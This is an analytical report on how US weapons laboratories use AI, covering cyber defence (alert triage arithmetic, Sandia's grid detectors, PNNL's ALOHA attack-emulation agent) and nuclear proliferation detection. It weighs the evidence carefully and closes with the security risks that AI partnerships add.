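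One plan under the Genesis Mission is to search the archives of old weapons tests. Herbert Lin has "no doubt" that they contain interesting things that nobody has found. He is probably right, but the search depends on accurate transcription. If a model misreads one digit in a handwritten note, the wrong number looks as reliable as any other. Before anyone feeds the results into a simulation, the laboratories could have people transcribe a few hundred pages by hand and publish the model's error rate on them, which would reveal nothing secret.

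The Genesis Mission also includes a plan for an automated system that schedules experiments, steers them in real time and runs the diagnostics. The system could be used at the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility at Los Alamos, where giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode. An implosion lasts a tiny fraction of a second and destroys the object, so "steering" there would have to mean choosing the next shot or adjusting the machines beforehand. Scheduling looks like the easiest of these uses to measure, because the laboratories could count the experiments they complete each year before and after introducing the system.

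Teresa Robbins's remark at the o3 launch about diagnostic data and experimental designs describes a current use of AI. But o3 had only just started running, so she was probably referring mostly to other AI tools.

### What a fair comparison would look like

The one success of Aires Tide is enough to show that a commercial model on a classified machine, physics simulations at another laboratory and a metal printer at a third site can together produce a vehicle that flies, at least at small scale. Before 2026, an outsider could reasonably have doubted this.

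Aires Tide's success is weak evidence of how the next project will go. Williams describes it as a proof of concept, and Patrick Hylton, Sandia's chief of staff for the Genesis Mission, calls it "the flagship demonstrator". NNSA announced it after it had worked, and outsiders don't know how many other pilots the laboratories started or whether any failed. If Aires Tide was the best of ten, the typical saving is probably much smaller. 3D Printing Industry also writes that NNSA still has to show that the approach scales beyond a single proof of concept.

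The easiest improvement would be to publish the data that Turner mentions, broken down by design, manufacturing and testing. That would replace the guesses in the table above with actual figures and show roughly how much of the saving came from printing.

Measuring how much the model contributed requires an experiment. Two teams could work from the same specification with the same printer and simulation codes, one using the frontier model and the other using ordinary optimisation software, which engineers have used for structural design for decades. The laboratory would record each team's engineering hours and computing time, then run both designs through the same full simulation. If Williams's cost estimate is right, printing both vehicles would add only a few hundred thousand dollars.

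Two teams could still differ through luck or skill, so comparing many smaller tasks would give a more reliable answer. A laboratory could take 40 jobs about the size of the payload structure in Turner's example, randomly assign which engineers get the model for which jobs, and compare the hours spent and the quality of the results. Before a sounding rocket flight, the team could also record the temperatures and vibrations it expects at each sensor. The measurements would then test both the vehicle and the simulations that guided the model.

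## Cyber defence: reported uses and test results

CSIS says that models installed beside secure systems at the weapons laboratories can help to "detect and counter cyber intrusions in real time". It also says that Sandia is developing AI "killer apps" for threat detection and decision support around nuclear command and control, the people and systems through which a president would order a nuclear strike. CSIS names no test for either claim, and Sandia's published work on threat detection concerns the electricity grid. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which does not design weapons, has published a more detailed test of a frontier model.

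### Where the claims lead

Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence* is the Sandia publication closest to the command-and-control claim. It reports on a two-day staff summit that drew more than 600 people and mentions about nine NNSA-funded AI projects for nuclear security, but it doesn't mention command and control. One of the nine might fit the CSIS description, and Sandia would have good reasons not to disclose it. Outsiders can't tell whether such a project exists or, if it does, whether it uses a frontier model.

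The real-time claim has slightly more support. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025, it listed better detection of cyber threats among the things the models might achieve, but reported no result. The closest example of countering an attack is a Sandia project to build a system that analyses power grid data, then chooses and carries out a response. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) lists it as research in progress.

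Some of Sandia's detectors are much older than frontier models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, testimony to Congress, Gaudioso (2024) described a "brain-inspired" security system that finds malicious users 100 times faster while drawing less power than a 60-watt light bulb. Gaudioso cited a 2019 Sandia brochure, published about three years before ChatGPT, and didn't say what the system was faster than. Gaudioso also said that Sandia chooses AI projects partly by considering which tools industry is unlikely to supply. This may be why its detectors tend to be small and specialised.

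Defenders have to spot unusual activity, decide which alerts deserve a person's attention (triage), find and patch flaws in their own software, and rehearse attacks on test systems. A model can help with one of these jobs and be nearly useless for another.

### Sandia's detector for the power grid

Georgios Fragkos leads Sandia's project, Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2), which the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office has funded since 2024. An earlier neural network from Sandia could detect a problem on the grid but not locate it, and operators need the location to shut an attack down.

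The team first writes a description of each piece of equipment in the grid, including what it connects to and what its sensors read. A language model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. A small conventional classifier then uses those numbers to decide whether a particular point in the grid is under attack. Sandia's announcements don't name the language model, and making embeddings doesn't require a frontier model.

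The researchers tested this on a simulated grid with 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches*. The simulated attack targeted the inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid and help keep its voltage steady. Such attacks are hard to spot because the readings stay within their normal range. The classifiers did well at detecting and locating the attack.

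Sandia Lab News reports that Fragkos spent two months preparing data by hand for a conventional system, which then detected threats with 85% accuracy. With the language model, it reports, training takes a couple of hours and accuracy is 95%. If both systems were given the same test, the error rate fell by two thirds.

The time saving is harder to interpret. Sandia says data preparation took about 90% of the two months, so automating all of it would still leave around six days of work. Either the remaining work also became much faster, or the "couple of hours" figure does not include all of it.

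Neither announcement splits the 5% of errors into missed attacks and false alarms. If 5% of normal readings set off an alarm, and the system checked each of the 64 solar systems and vehicles once an hour, it would raise about 77 false alarms a day on this small network. A utility has many thousands of devices, so its operators would probably stop reading the alerts.

Fragkos also wants to know when the language model makes things up, because an invented reading could hide an attack or falsely indicate one. Fragkos calls this "still a big question mark". In July 2026, Fragkos still hoped to test the system with a utility company. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026), published in September, describes the project as already "enabling utility operators" to find threats, which seems premature.

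The earlier neural network has come closer to use on a working grid. According to Sandia Lab News' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence*, it runs on cheap single-board computers. Sandia staff have worked on connecting it to a test site of New Mexico's main electricity company. Neither detector needs a model on a classified supercomputer, so they provide little evidence for co-location.

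### Watching a supercomputer

Normal behaviour should be easier to learn on a classified supercomputer than on an office network, so an intruder should stand out more. The supercomputer has no internet connection, and only cleared users can access it. They connect through a few login nodes, queue jobs, and often run the same code hundreds of times with slightly different inputs. An office network carries email, web traffic and attachments for people whose work varies from day to day.

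This is only partly true. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide written with staff from Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, points out that most supercomputers serve many projects and groups of users, which makes security more complicated than in an office. Venado, for example, serves three laboratories. Scientists also write their own programs, so an unfamiliar program is not suspicious in itself. AI agents may make the jobs less predictable. When a Livermore agent launches 1,800 simulations in a campaign, its behaviour is unlike that of any human user in the detector's data.

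Supercomputers are also more sensitive to slowdowns than office computers. Security software that takes 2% of an office computer's time causes no trouble, but on Livermore's Tuolumne the same 2% would take up the capacity of 23 of its 1,152 nodes. The loss can be larger in practice because the nodes working on one simulation exchange results at every time step, so if monitoring delays one node, all the others wait for it. Guo (2024), in *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, writes that security is valuable only as long as it doesn't significantly slow the machine.

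The fastest parts of a supercomputer are also the hardest to observe. Nodes can read each other's memory directly, bypassing the core of the operating system, which security software normally monitors. The scheduler logs jobs, but it often records only the program's name, which may be "a.out", the default name a compiler gives any program.

*Catch Me If You Can*, a 2020 paper on supercomputer monitoring, proposes identifying programs by their electricity use, which doesn't slow the machine. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) examines the login nodes of Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer and relates users' activity there to misuse and performance problems. Login nodes are a sensible place to look because people type commands there and the simulations run elsewhere.

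In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, which adapts 60 standard security controls to supercomputers. NIST's guidance does not automatically apply to national security systems, so it covers the laboratories' classified machines only if the responsible officials adopt it.

### Ten thousand false alarms

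A typical language-model detector cuts the logs into short sessions, converts each session into numbers, and scores how unusual it looks, according to the review *LLM4Log* (2026). The review notes that anomalies in logs typically point to faults, wrong settings or slow performance, so most unusual sessions have innocent causes. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and runs ordinary commands may not look unusual.

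When attacks are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, 10 of them hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average it will catch 9.9 of the 10 hostile events, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 1,000 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the day's alerts take about 830 hours, or the full working day of more than 100 people.

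Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026), in *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models*, warn that the usual scores mislead in security work. On the network described earlier, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9999% of events and catch no attacks. F1, another common score, combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are real. The detector described earlier would have an F1 score of 0.99 on a test set in which half the events are attacks, but only 0.002 on that network.

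Defenders can improve the trade-off because an intrusion usually leaves several traces. If the 10 hostile events belong to one intruder, catching any one of them may be enough. A stricter detector might catch only half of hostile events but flag only 0.001% of harmless ones, leaving about 100 false alarms a day. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing all 10 events would be about one in 1,000. Misses usually aren't independent, because a careful intruder tries to look normal every time, so the true chance would be higher.

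### What triage by a language model would have to achieve

In triage, a language model reads the alerts raised by a detector that uses less compute and discards those that look harmless. LogRAG, a system described in *From Noise to Signal* (2026), works this way and gives the model related material to consult. Analysts do much the same, checking whether the user works on the project involved, whether the machine was under maintenance, and whether the command makes sense given the ones before it.

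The table shows how this could affect the 10,000 alerts. "Triage accuracy" here means both the share of real alerts the model keeps and the share of false alarms it discards.

| Triage accuracy | Hostile events kept per day | False alarms left per day | Share of alerts that are real | Analysts' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| 95% | 9.4 | 500 | 2% | 42 hours |
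| 99% | 9.8 | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% | under 2 hours |

At 95%, the model would save most of the work, but five analysts would still spend all day on alerts, 49 in 50 of them false. At 99%, one person could almost handle the alerts. A laboratory should therefore ask a supplier what share of another detector's false alarms the model discards and how many real attacks it discards with them, because an accuracy score on a public collection of logs measures neither.

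These levels are harder to reach than they look, because the harmless events that arrive for triage are ones a detector has already wrongly flagged. A model given the same information will tend to make the same mistakes, so it needs information the detector didn't have, such as project records or maintenance schedules. This is a decent argument for co-location at a weapons laboratory, because the records that explain an unusual job on a classified machine are probably classified too.

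According to *From Noise to Signal*, telling the model in the prompt which suspicious words to look for may change how it classifies borderline cases. Software updates can also change the format of logs, so a laboratory would need to retest the model after each one. The model also reads text that an intruder may have written, and the intruder could use that text to attack the model itself.

Speed is less of a problem. Chagna and Goldschmidt trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, that takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per session and costs less than $50 a day to run. At that rate, one copy could check 10,000 alerts in 50 to 85 minutes, but reading a day's 10 million events one by one would take it 35 to 58 days. A frontier model would be slower and more expensive, so it makes more sense for triage than for the first pass.

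A wrongly discarded alert is more dangerous than a false alarm, because nobody looks at it again. At 99% accuracy, the model in the example would discard about 36 hostile events a year. Planting known attacks in the alert stream and counting how many the model discards would measure these errors far better than having analysts reread a random sample of discarded alerts. Hostile events would be so rare among those alerts that the sample would seldom include one.

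### Flaws in the laboratories' own software

Frontier models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities, mistakes in software that an attacker could exploit. A defender who uses these models has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a patch, check that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and install it. Confirming a flaw is often straightforward, because a test program either triggers it or doesn't. This makes finding vulnerabilities better suited to language models than spotting intruders, where the right answer may stay unknown for months.

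Most of the time spent patching a weapons code could go to checking the patch. A small change can alter the numerical results, so staff would have to repeat the verification tests before relying on the code again. Updating a supporting library can also cause problems, because some programs build only with particular versions, as in Livermore's experiments with Gemini agents.

A laboratory could send open-source software to a model in the cloud for analysis, since anyone can already read the code. In principle, o3 on Venado could analyse a classified code, but the strongest cyber models have come from Anthropic, and access to them has been a political matter.

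Anthropic at first let only around 40 organisations use its cyber model, Mythos, because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency was among the users, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. It was unclear how the agency used Mythos. Most other organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

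Civilian agencies had a slower start. In early June their technology chiefs were still waiting for White House guidance on how to get and use the model, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, got full access to a version called Mythos Preview at about that time, according to a 17 June report, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

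By then, Anthropic had withdrawn the newer Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. One reason for the order was the weakness in the safeguards of Fable 5, which has the same underlying model. Officials also reportedly worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. CISA apparently kept Mythos Preview, so the order may not have covered it.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Anthropic said these organisations "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Other requirements stayed in force, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

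It isn't publicly known whether any national laboratory was among them. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) names none, and Anthropic didn't say how many organisations would regain access. The Department of Energy may well have wanted access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that an administration official said in April that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models, and gave the department as an example of an agency with no stake in the dispute. But even a laboratory on the list might have had difficulty using the model, because the June order barred foreign nationals from using it and the laboratories employ many foreign scientists on unclassified work.

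### Rehearsing attacks at Pacific Northwest

When an organisation suffers a cyberattack, other defenders usually receive a written description of it. To find out whether the attack would work on their own systems, they have to rebuild and run it, a process called adversary emulation. A complex attack can have 100 steps, and rebuilding one can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

A team led by Loc Truong at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built an agent called ALOHA to simulate cyberattacks faster. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes how it works. A person enters a description of an attack in plain English. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, works out the steps and carries them out with Caldera, a free attack simulation program. When a step fails, the agent tries to fix it. Defenders then strengthen the system and run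 the attack again. All of this takes place on a test network with no outside connection.

The main test used a realistic water treatment plant model that the laboratory runs for CISA. ALOHA rebuilt an attack of more than 100 steps in three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that the test used Claude Sonnet 4 and took place in the summer of 2025, so a current model would probably do better. In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied to bypass a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method without being told to.

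Pacific Northwest estimates that people would need several weeks to do what ALOHA did in three hours. If several weeks means at least 80 working hours, ALOHA was more than 25 times faster, but the laboratory does not report timing a human team on rebuilding this attack. In its press release, the laboratory writes that "defending against" the attack took three hours, while Anthropic writes that rebuilding it took three hours. Anthropic's wording is more plausible, since patching the plant and testing the patches would take extra time.

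Even with these caveats, ALOHA is better evidence than the detection figures. It uses a named frontier model on a realistic task, and it is immediately clear whether each step succeeded. False alarms hardly matter, because the defenders launched every attack on the test network themselves.

If the rebuilt attack fails against a strengthened system, the new defences may have stopped it, or ALOHA may have rebuilt it badly. The team can tell which happened by first running the attack on the unprotected system, where it should succeed, and then repeating exactly the same attack after each change. This is harder with an agent that invents a new method whenever a step fails, because the second attack may differ from the first. Defenders would need to save the steps that worked and replay them unchanged, then let the agent improvise in a separate run.

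Truong wants people to try ALOHA on other kinds of systems next. A classified supercomputer would be a very different target from a water plant, and the laboratory would need a test copy of its software and network to avoid attacking the machine that holds the weapons codes. Because of Trump's February order against Anthropic's technology, a weapons laboratory might also have to adapt ALOHA to another company's model.

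The researchers also hope to release ALOHA as open source eventually, according to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. This would help small utilities that can't afford weeks of specialists' time, but it would also give attackers a tool for turning written accounts of old attacks into working ones. The case for release therefore depends on whether defenders would patch their systems faster than attackers could adapt the tool.

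## Tracking proliferation: reported uses and detection studies

Analysts who look for secret nuclear weapons programmes, like people who watch for intruders, find that nearly everything they see is innocent, but they have far fewer past cases to learn from. CSIS says that Livermore's Global Security Directorate uses "advanced computing and sensing" to track the spread of nuclear weapons, but names no AI model. The Genesis Mission includes more ambitious plans. There is no public evidence that a commercial frontier model does this work at a weapons laboratory today, and the best published results come from small, specialised models that identify radioactive material.

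### What gives a programme away

A country needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) write that enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel either gives off detectable emissions or takes large plants. The final assembly of a weapon can happen in a small laboratory, so monitoring concentrates on the material.

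The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, combines government declarations and its inspectors' findings with other sources, from trade databases to social media. It acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, about three times as many as in 2017 (Parada, Martindale et al., *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, 2024). Analysts can compare images taken at different times to find new buildings or mines, and vapour from cooling towers helps them estimate how much nuclear material a plant uses or produces. Trade data can reveal purchases of controlled goods, such as the special steel in enrichment centrifuges. At declared plants, inspectors use seals, cameras and operating records to check that nobody has moved material elsewhere.

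Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A new building beside a reactor may be a waste store, and much of the equipment for making weapons also has civilian uses. Officials expect the growth of civilian nuclear power to make civilian and weapons activity harder to tell apart, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a later and longer version of its February 2026 list of research problems.

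Finding no signs of a nuclear weapons programme is weak evidence that none exists. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme until 1991, because it relied on undeclared sites and foreign purchases. After investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology, governments began to combine trade and shipping records in new ways.

### How the signals add up

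Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a certain site belongs to a secret weapons programme. They then find three indicators. The strength of each is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up at secret weapons sites than at innocent ones. A satellite image shows a building with an unusually large power supply. If half of secret sites have one and only 5% of innocent sites do, the ratio is 10. A customs record of a suspicious purchase has a ratio of 5, and a news article about the site has a ratio of 4. If the indicators are independent, the analysts can multiply:

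$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 10 \times 5 \times 4 = \frac{200}{1000} = \frac{1}{5}$$

Odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of about 17%. That would justify more satellite images or a request for an inspection, but not an accusation. The strongest indicator alone would only have raised the odds to 1 to 100. To reach even odds with one indicator, analysts would need a likelihood ratio of 1,000, such as from a sign found at every secret site but at only one in a thousand innocent sites.

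If the journalist wrote the article after seeing the same customs record, the article adds no evidence, and the correct odds are 1 to 20, or just under 5%. Analysts who count the article overstate the probability of a weapons programme by a factor of 3.5. If the customs record also turns out to be a clerical error, neither indicator counts as evidence and the odds return to 1 to 100.

Shared sources are easy to miss when a language model summarises hundreds of reports, because the same fact may appear in different words. The indicators also stop being independent if one model interprets all the evidence, since it may repeat the same mistake.

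### What Livermore and the Genesis Mission have announced

The closest public match to the CSIS description is Advanced Data Analytics for Proliferation Detection, a project that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched in 2018 with Los Alamos, Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. Physical measurements can reveal a lot about a known site, but they can't cover enough of the world quickly enough to find a small hidden one. The team therefore wants to combine them with indirect signs, such as the business activity that supports an enrichment plant. The project uses machine learning guided by physics models and predates frontier language models. Livermore's account of the work includes no detection rates.

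Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nonproliferation and Arms Control* describes the directorate's help with inspections, export controls and treaty verification, but does not mention AI. The organisation may be changing. According to the laboratory's *Global Security*, a new Strategic Threat Analysis and Response Directorate got its first head on 1 October 2026 and will bring together some of the laboratory's partnership programmes.

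Three of the Genesis problems concern threats from outside the US stockpile. For one of them, detecting proliferation, the department wants to develop foundation models, which are large models trained on general data that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Problem | What the Department of Energy wants | Status | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting proliferation | Foundation models and agents that combine satellite images, environmental sensors, intelligence and public data to flag unusual activity | Plan | Models still to be developed, no commercial one named |
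| Responding to nuclear or radiological attacks | A continuously learning system that combines sensors, simulations and intelligence reports, with agents for drones and robots | Plan; emergency teams now rely on manual review and AI models that don't adapt to new data | None named |
| Nuclear forensics | Tools that analyse samples and debris to help trace a material or device to its source | Plan to extend existing tools | None named |

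The Department of Energy wrote on its June 2025 web page that AI tools "are enhancing" pattern recognition and anomaly detection in this field, but it named no system. NNSA's nonproliferation office was already funding foundation models and AI agents by January 2025, according to the *White Paper on Software Infrastructure for Advanced Nuclear Physics Computing* (2025). The think tank IFP writes that the original 26 Genesis problems came largely from existing laboratory projects.

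Proliferation detection is one of the better arguments for running frontier models on laboratory supercomputers, because most of the information that would make a laboratory's system better than a public one is in classified intelligence reports. The o3 model on Venado could in principle read these reports, but nobody has announced that it does.

In its February list, the Department of Energy said these systems would need red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make them fail) and human approval that auditors could check. Forensic systems would also need a documented chain of custody and expert oversight. The later descriptions of the same three problems omit these requirements, although the department still wants "auditable" AI for emergencies. The change may be only editorial. But a system that keeps learning needs more testing than a fixed one, because test results may not hold for later versions.

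### Identifying radioactive material

Radioactive isotopes give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector that measures those energies can identify the isotopes. Small neural networks suit this task well, and larger frontier language models have no obvious advantage at it. Neither of the two main recent studies used a frontier language model.

The first study is about searching a city for a radioactive source. Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, trained three kinds of neural network at Pacific Northwest on 300 simulated one-hour drives and tested them on 300 more. The sources ranged from medical isotopes to weapons-grade plutonium. The networks treated successive seconds of detector data somewhat like the colour layers of an image, which let them use changes in the signal as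 the detector passed a source.

The best network detected 43% of the sources and identified the correct isotope for 29.5%, with less than one false alarm an hour. The best earlier method, which separates each measurement into typical background and known sources, detected 41.5% and identified 26.3%. The team that built the simulation deliberately made the sources faint enough that standard methods should find only about half.

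With a stricter limit on false alarms, the older method did better. Stricter limits are probably the ones that matter in a real search, because twenty vehicles each raising one false alarm an hour would produce 160 in an eight-hour shift, and somebody would have to investigate every one.

Forensics staff have more time and much better detectors. *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) describes work using about 1,600 real measurements from Pacific Northwest of various combinations of 65 isotopes. The best model, built from decision trees, had an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for standard commercial software. On 123 newer measurements, the scores were 0.92 and 0.80.

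The gain came from fewer false identifications. On the newer measurements, about 8% of the isotopes the model reported weren't there, compared with 32% for the software. But the model missed 8% of the isotopes that were present, compared with 3% for the software, so an investigator who must not overlook a rare isotope may still want the software's longer list. Expert analysts had also checked and refitted the peaks in each measurement before the model received them, so some of the slow work remains.

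After identifying the isotopes in a sample, forensic analysts have to compare it with the recorded signatures of known materials to trace it to a particular reactor or plant. The Department of Energy listed libraries of these signatures among the things it still had to build.

### Reading images and documents

Language models are more useful for the reading that analysts do. In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (2023), Anderson, Stewart and colleagues from four national laboratories describe NukeLM, an early language model. Pacific Northwest trained it on research abstracts from the Department of Energy's archive, then taught it to sort abstracts into 60 subjects. This sorting could help analysts notice what other countries are researching.

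The same work compares three ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. All three were right 67% to 69% of the time, and their stated confidence was off by about 13 percentage points on average. The team had tuned them to similar confidence errors so it could compare them on other measures. A frontier model would probably sort abstracts better today, but combining evidence also requires accurate confidence levels, because an overconfident model inflates the likelihood ratios it supplies.

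Los Alamos has built a framework for testing foundation models on satellite images, and used it to compare how well two kinds of neural network classify scenes from different regions. This is a much simpler task than recognising a hidden weapons plant. The published work in this field that comes closest to using a frontier model may be Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*. The team asked language models to identify locations mentioned in public text, which is hard when several towns share a name or the description is vague. They concluded that the models could speed up the work considerably, but that the answers had to be checked by people and against authoritative maps.

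### Few real cases, simulated data and deception

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Even counting programmes that failed or stopped, there are too few confirmed cases to train a model on or to estimate likelihood ratios with much confidence. If the 50% figure for the building in the example above came from five of ten known programmes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. The ratio of 10 could then be anywhere from about 4 to 16, and the final odds anywhere between roughly 1 to 13 and 1 to 3.

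Models can fail on rare mixtures even when the collection of measurements is fairly large. Emmons and colleagues found that their models missed cadmium-109 in a few samples that contained much more radioactive silver than cadmium. Fewer than 10 of the 1,600 measurements in their main collection had that mixture. Anderson and colleagues warn that developers with little data tend to test on the same cases repeatedly, which makes their models look better than they are.

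Simulations can supply more examples, but models trained on them often do worse on real measurements. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026), a model trained on simulated data identified 75% of real test samples correctly. After further training that also used unlabelled real measurements, it identified 90%. This improvement takes little effort when a team can collect measurements where it will use the detector, but that is impossible at an undiscovered plant. For this reason, Livermore's project relies on test sites where researchers know what is happening and can label, for example, which vibrations came from construction equipment.

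A country with a secret programme will also try to mislead whoever is looking for it. Parada and colleagues warn that governments could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activity or to incriminate another country. Altering aerial pictures is an old practice. A Swedish agency once covered a government headquarters with drawn-in trees and fields. The IAEA's software collects documents from the web every day, so anyone can publish a fake where the software is likely to find it. If several websites repeat one forged shipping record, the copies look like independent confirmation, and a system that multiplies ratios will count the record several times. IAEA experts validate such information before they use it, which helps, but the volume keeps growing.

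Allison and Herzog describe this as a race between hiding and finding. In their model, detection starts with a 30-point lead, a number they chose rather than measured. More usefully, they observe that detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as it did after Iraq and Khan, while commercial AI improves continuously. I think this is a good reason to test detection systems against deliberate fakes now, before a real case exposes the weakness.

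### Lin's warning about oracles

Herbert Lin told Scientific American that AI is not "an oracle that can tell you truth", though many people think it is. He was referring particularly to judgements about actual or possible attacks. The stakes are highest in forensics, where the Department of Energy wants fast attribution to lead to "decisive American retribution". A wrong answer could lead to retribution against the wrong country, and working faster leaves less time to find the mistake.

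Asking the model to explain itself isn't enough. Anderson and colleagues describe an image model, first trained on ordinary photographs, that researchers used to classify signals displayed as pictures. It sometimes based its answer on the vertical stripes that experts had expected it to use, but classified them as "curtains".

Parada and colleagues suggest running AI in parallel with expert analysis, as a second opinion. This works best if the experts write down their own estimate before they see the model's, because people tend to adjust towards a number they have already seen. A disagreement is then useful information, and somebody should have to explain it before the assessment continues.

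Analysts could also require the system to show the original record behind each indicator, and count each record once. Retrieval makes this easier because the model answers from documents the analyst can open. Retrieval can't show whether a document is genuine, so the analyst would still have to trace it to its original source, such as a customs office or photographer.

Finally, the laboratories could record a model's answers, along with its confidence at the time, and check them against later evidence. Secret weapons programmes are too rare to test whether the model is right one time in six when it says "17%". But analysts also ask many smaller questions, such as whether a new building is a waste store or whether a reactor was running last month, and later images or inspections often settle them. A few hundred of those answers would show how reliable the model's confidence is on ordinary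 questions. It would probably be less reliable for a site that someone is trying to hide.

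## Analysts' arguments about the risks

Venado has no internet connection, so a foreign intelligence service can't hack into it directly from abroad. The companies and research networks that work with the laboratories are much easier to reach. Jacob Wentz argues in his analysis for CSIS that partnerships with AI companies therefore widen the "attack surface", the number of places where an intruder might get in.

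### More places to break into

Wentz accepts that classified weapons systems sit on closed networks, although even these are not immune to attack. But AI projects also use less restricted systems, such as the machines that train models, the storage areas where staff prepare data, and cloud tools for collaboration. The Genesis Mission's consortium also connects companies, universities and nonprofit groups with the national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy. Security standards vary among these organisations. Wentz expects thieves, who prefer weak defences, to take valuable data from a partner without breaking into NNSA.

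Hackers have repeatedly got into the outer systems of the nuclear complex. In July 2025, they exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document management software, to break into NNSA and hundreds of other organisations. Microsoft blamed three Chinese groups for exploiting the flaws (Salem, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*, 2025). A person with knowledge of the breach knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information (Bloomberg Law, *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack*, 2025). Hackers used the same flaws against the Kansas City plant, which later printed Aires Tide. ExecutiveBiz dates that attack to 18 July, a day before Microsoft released its patches, and reports that it affected "a very small number of systems".

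Hackers linked to China broke into Idaho National Laboratory, which researches reactors, through an internet-facing application that still had its default login details, according to the laboratory's security chief, Robert Roser (FedTech, *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap*, 2026). The laboratory had no list of the applications it exposed to the internet. Its security software detected the intruders but couldn't act, because staff had restricted it after users complained that it slowed their work. Supercomputer users have even more reason to complain about such delays.

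Attackers can also use email to try to get into the laboratories' systems. In 2022 a Russian group made fake login pages for Livermore, Argonne and Brookhaven and emailed the links to nuclear scientists. NNSA found no evidence that the attempt affected its systems, according to FedTech's *House Committees' Inquiry into National Labs Spotlights the Threat of Spear-Phishing* (2023).

AI companies are targets too. Wentz notes that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems, and that the Chinese group Silk Typhoon has used stolen access keys and hijacked cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

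None of the laboratory break-ins is known to have come through an AI partnership. The hackers used document software, a neglected application and email, which the laboratories would have had even without OpenAI or Anthropic. The break-ins support Wentz's premise that the outer systems are weak, but they don't show how much risk the partnerships add.

The added risk could still be large. If each partner independently had a 2% chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 10% with five partners and 64% with 50. The damage would depend on what the partner held. OpenAI doesn't receive the questions and answers from Venado, so a thief who broke into the company might get the model's weights but not the laboratory's secrets. A thief who broke into a university with a copy of a laboratory's dataset could take all of it.

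A shared computing centre could lose much more. Yee reports in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that a hacker claims to have stolen over 10 petabytes of data, including missile schematics, from a supercomputing centre in Tianjin that serves more than 6,000 clients. If the theft happened, it shows the danger of hosting defence work alongside thousands of other customers. Venado serves far fewer people, all with security clearances.

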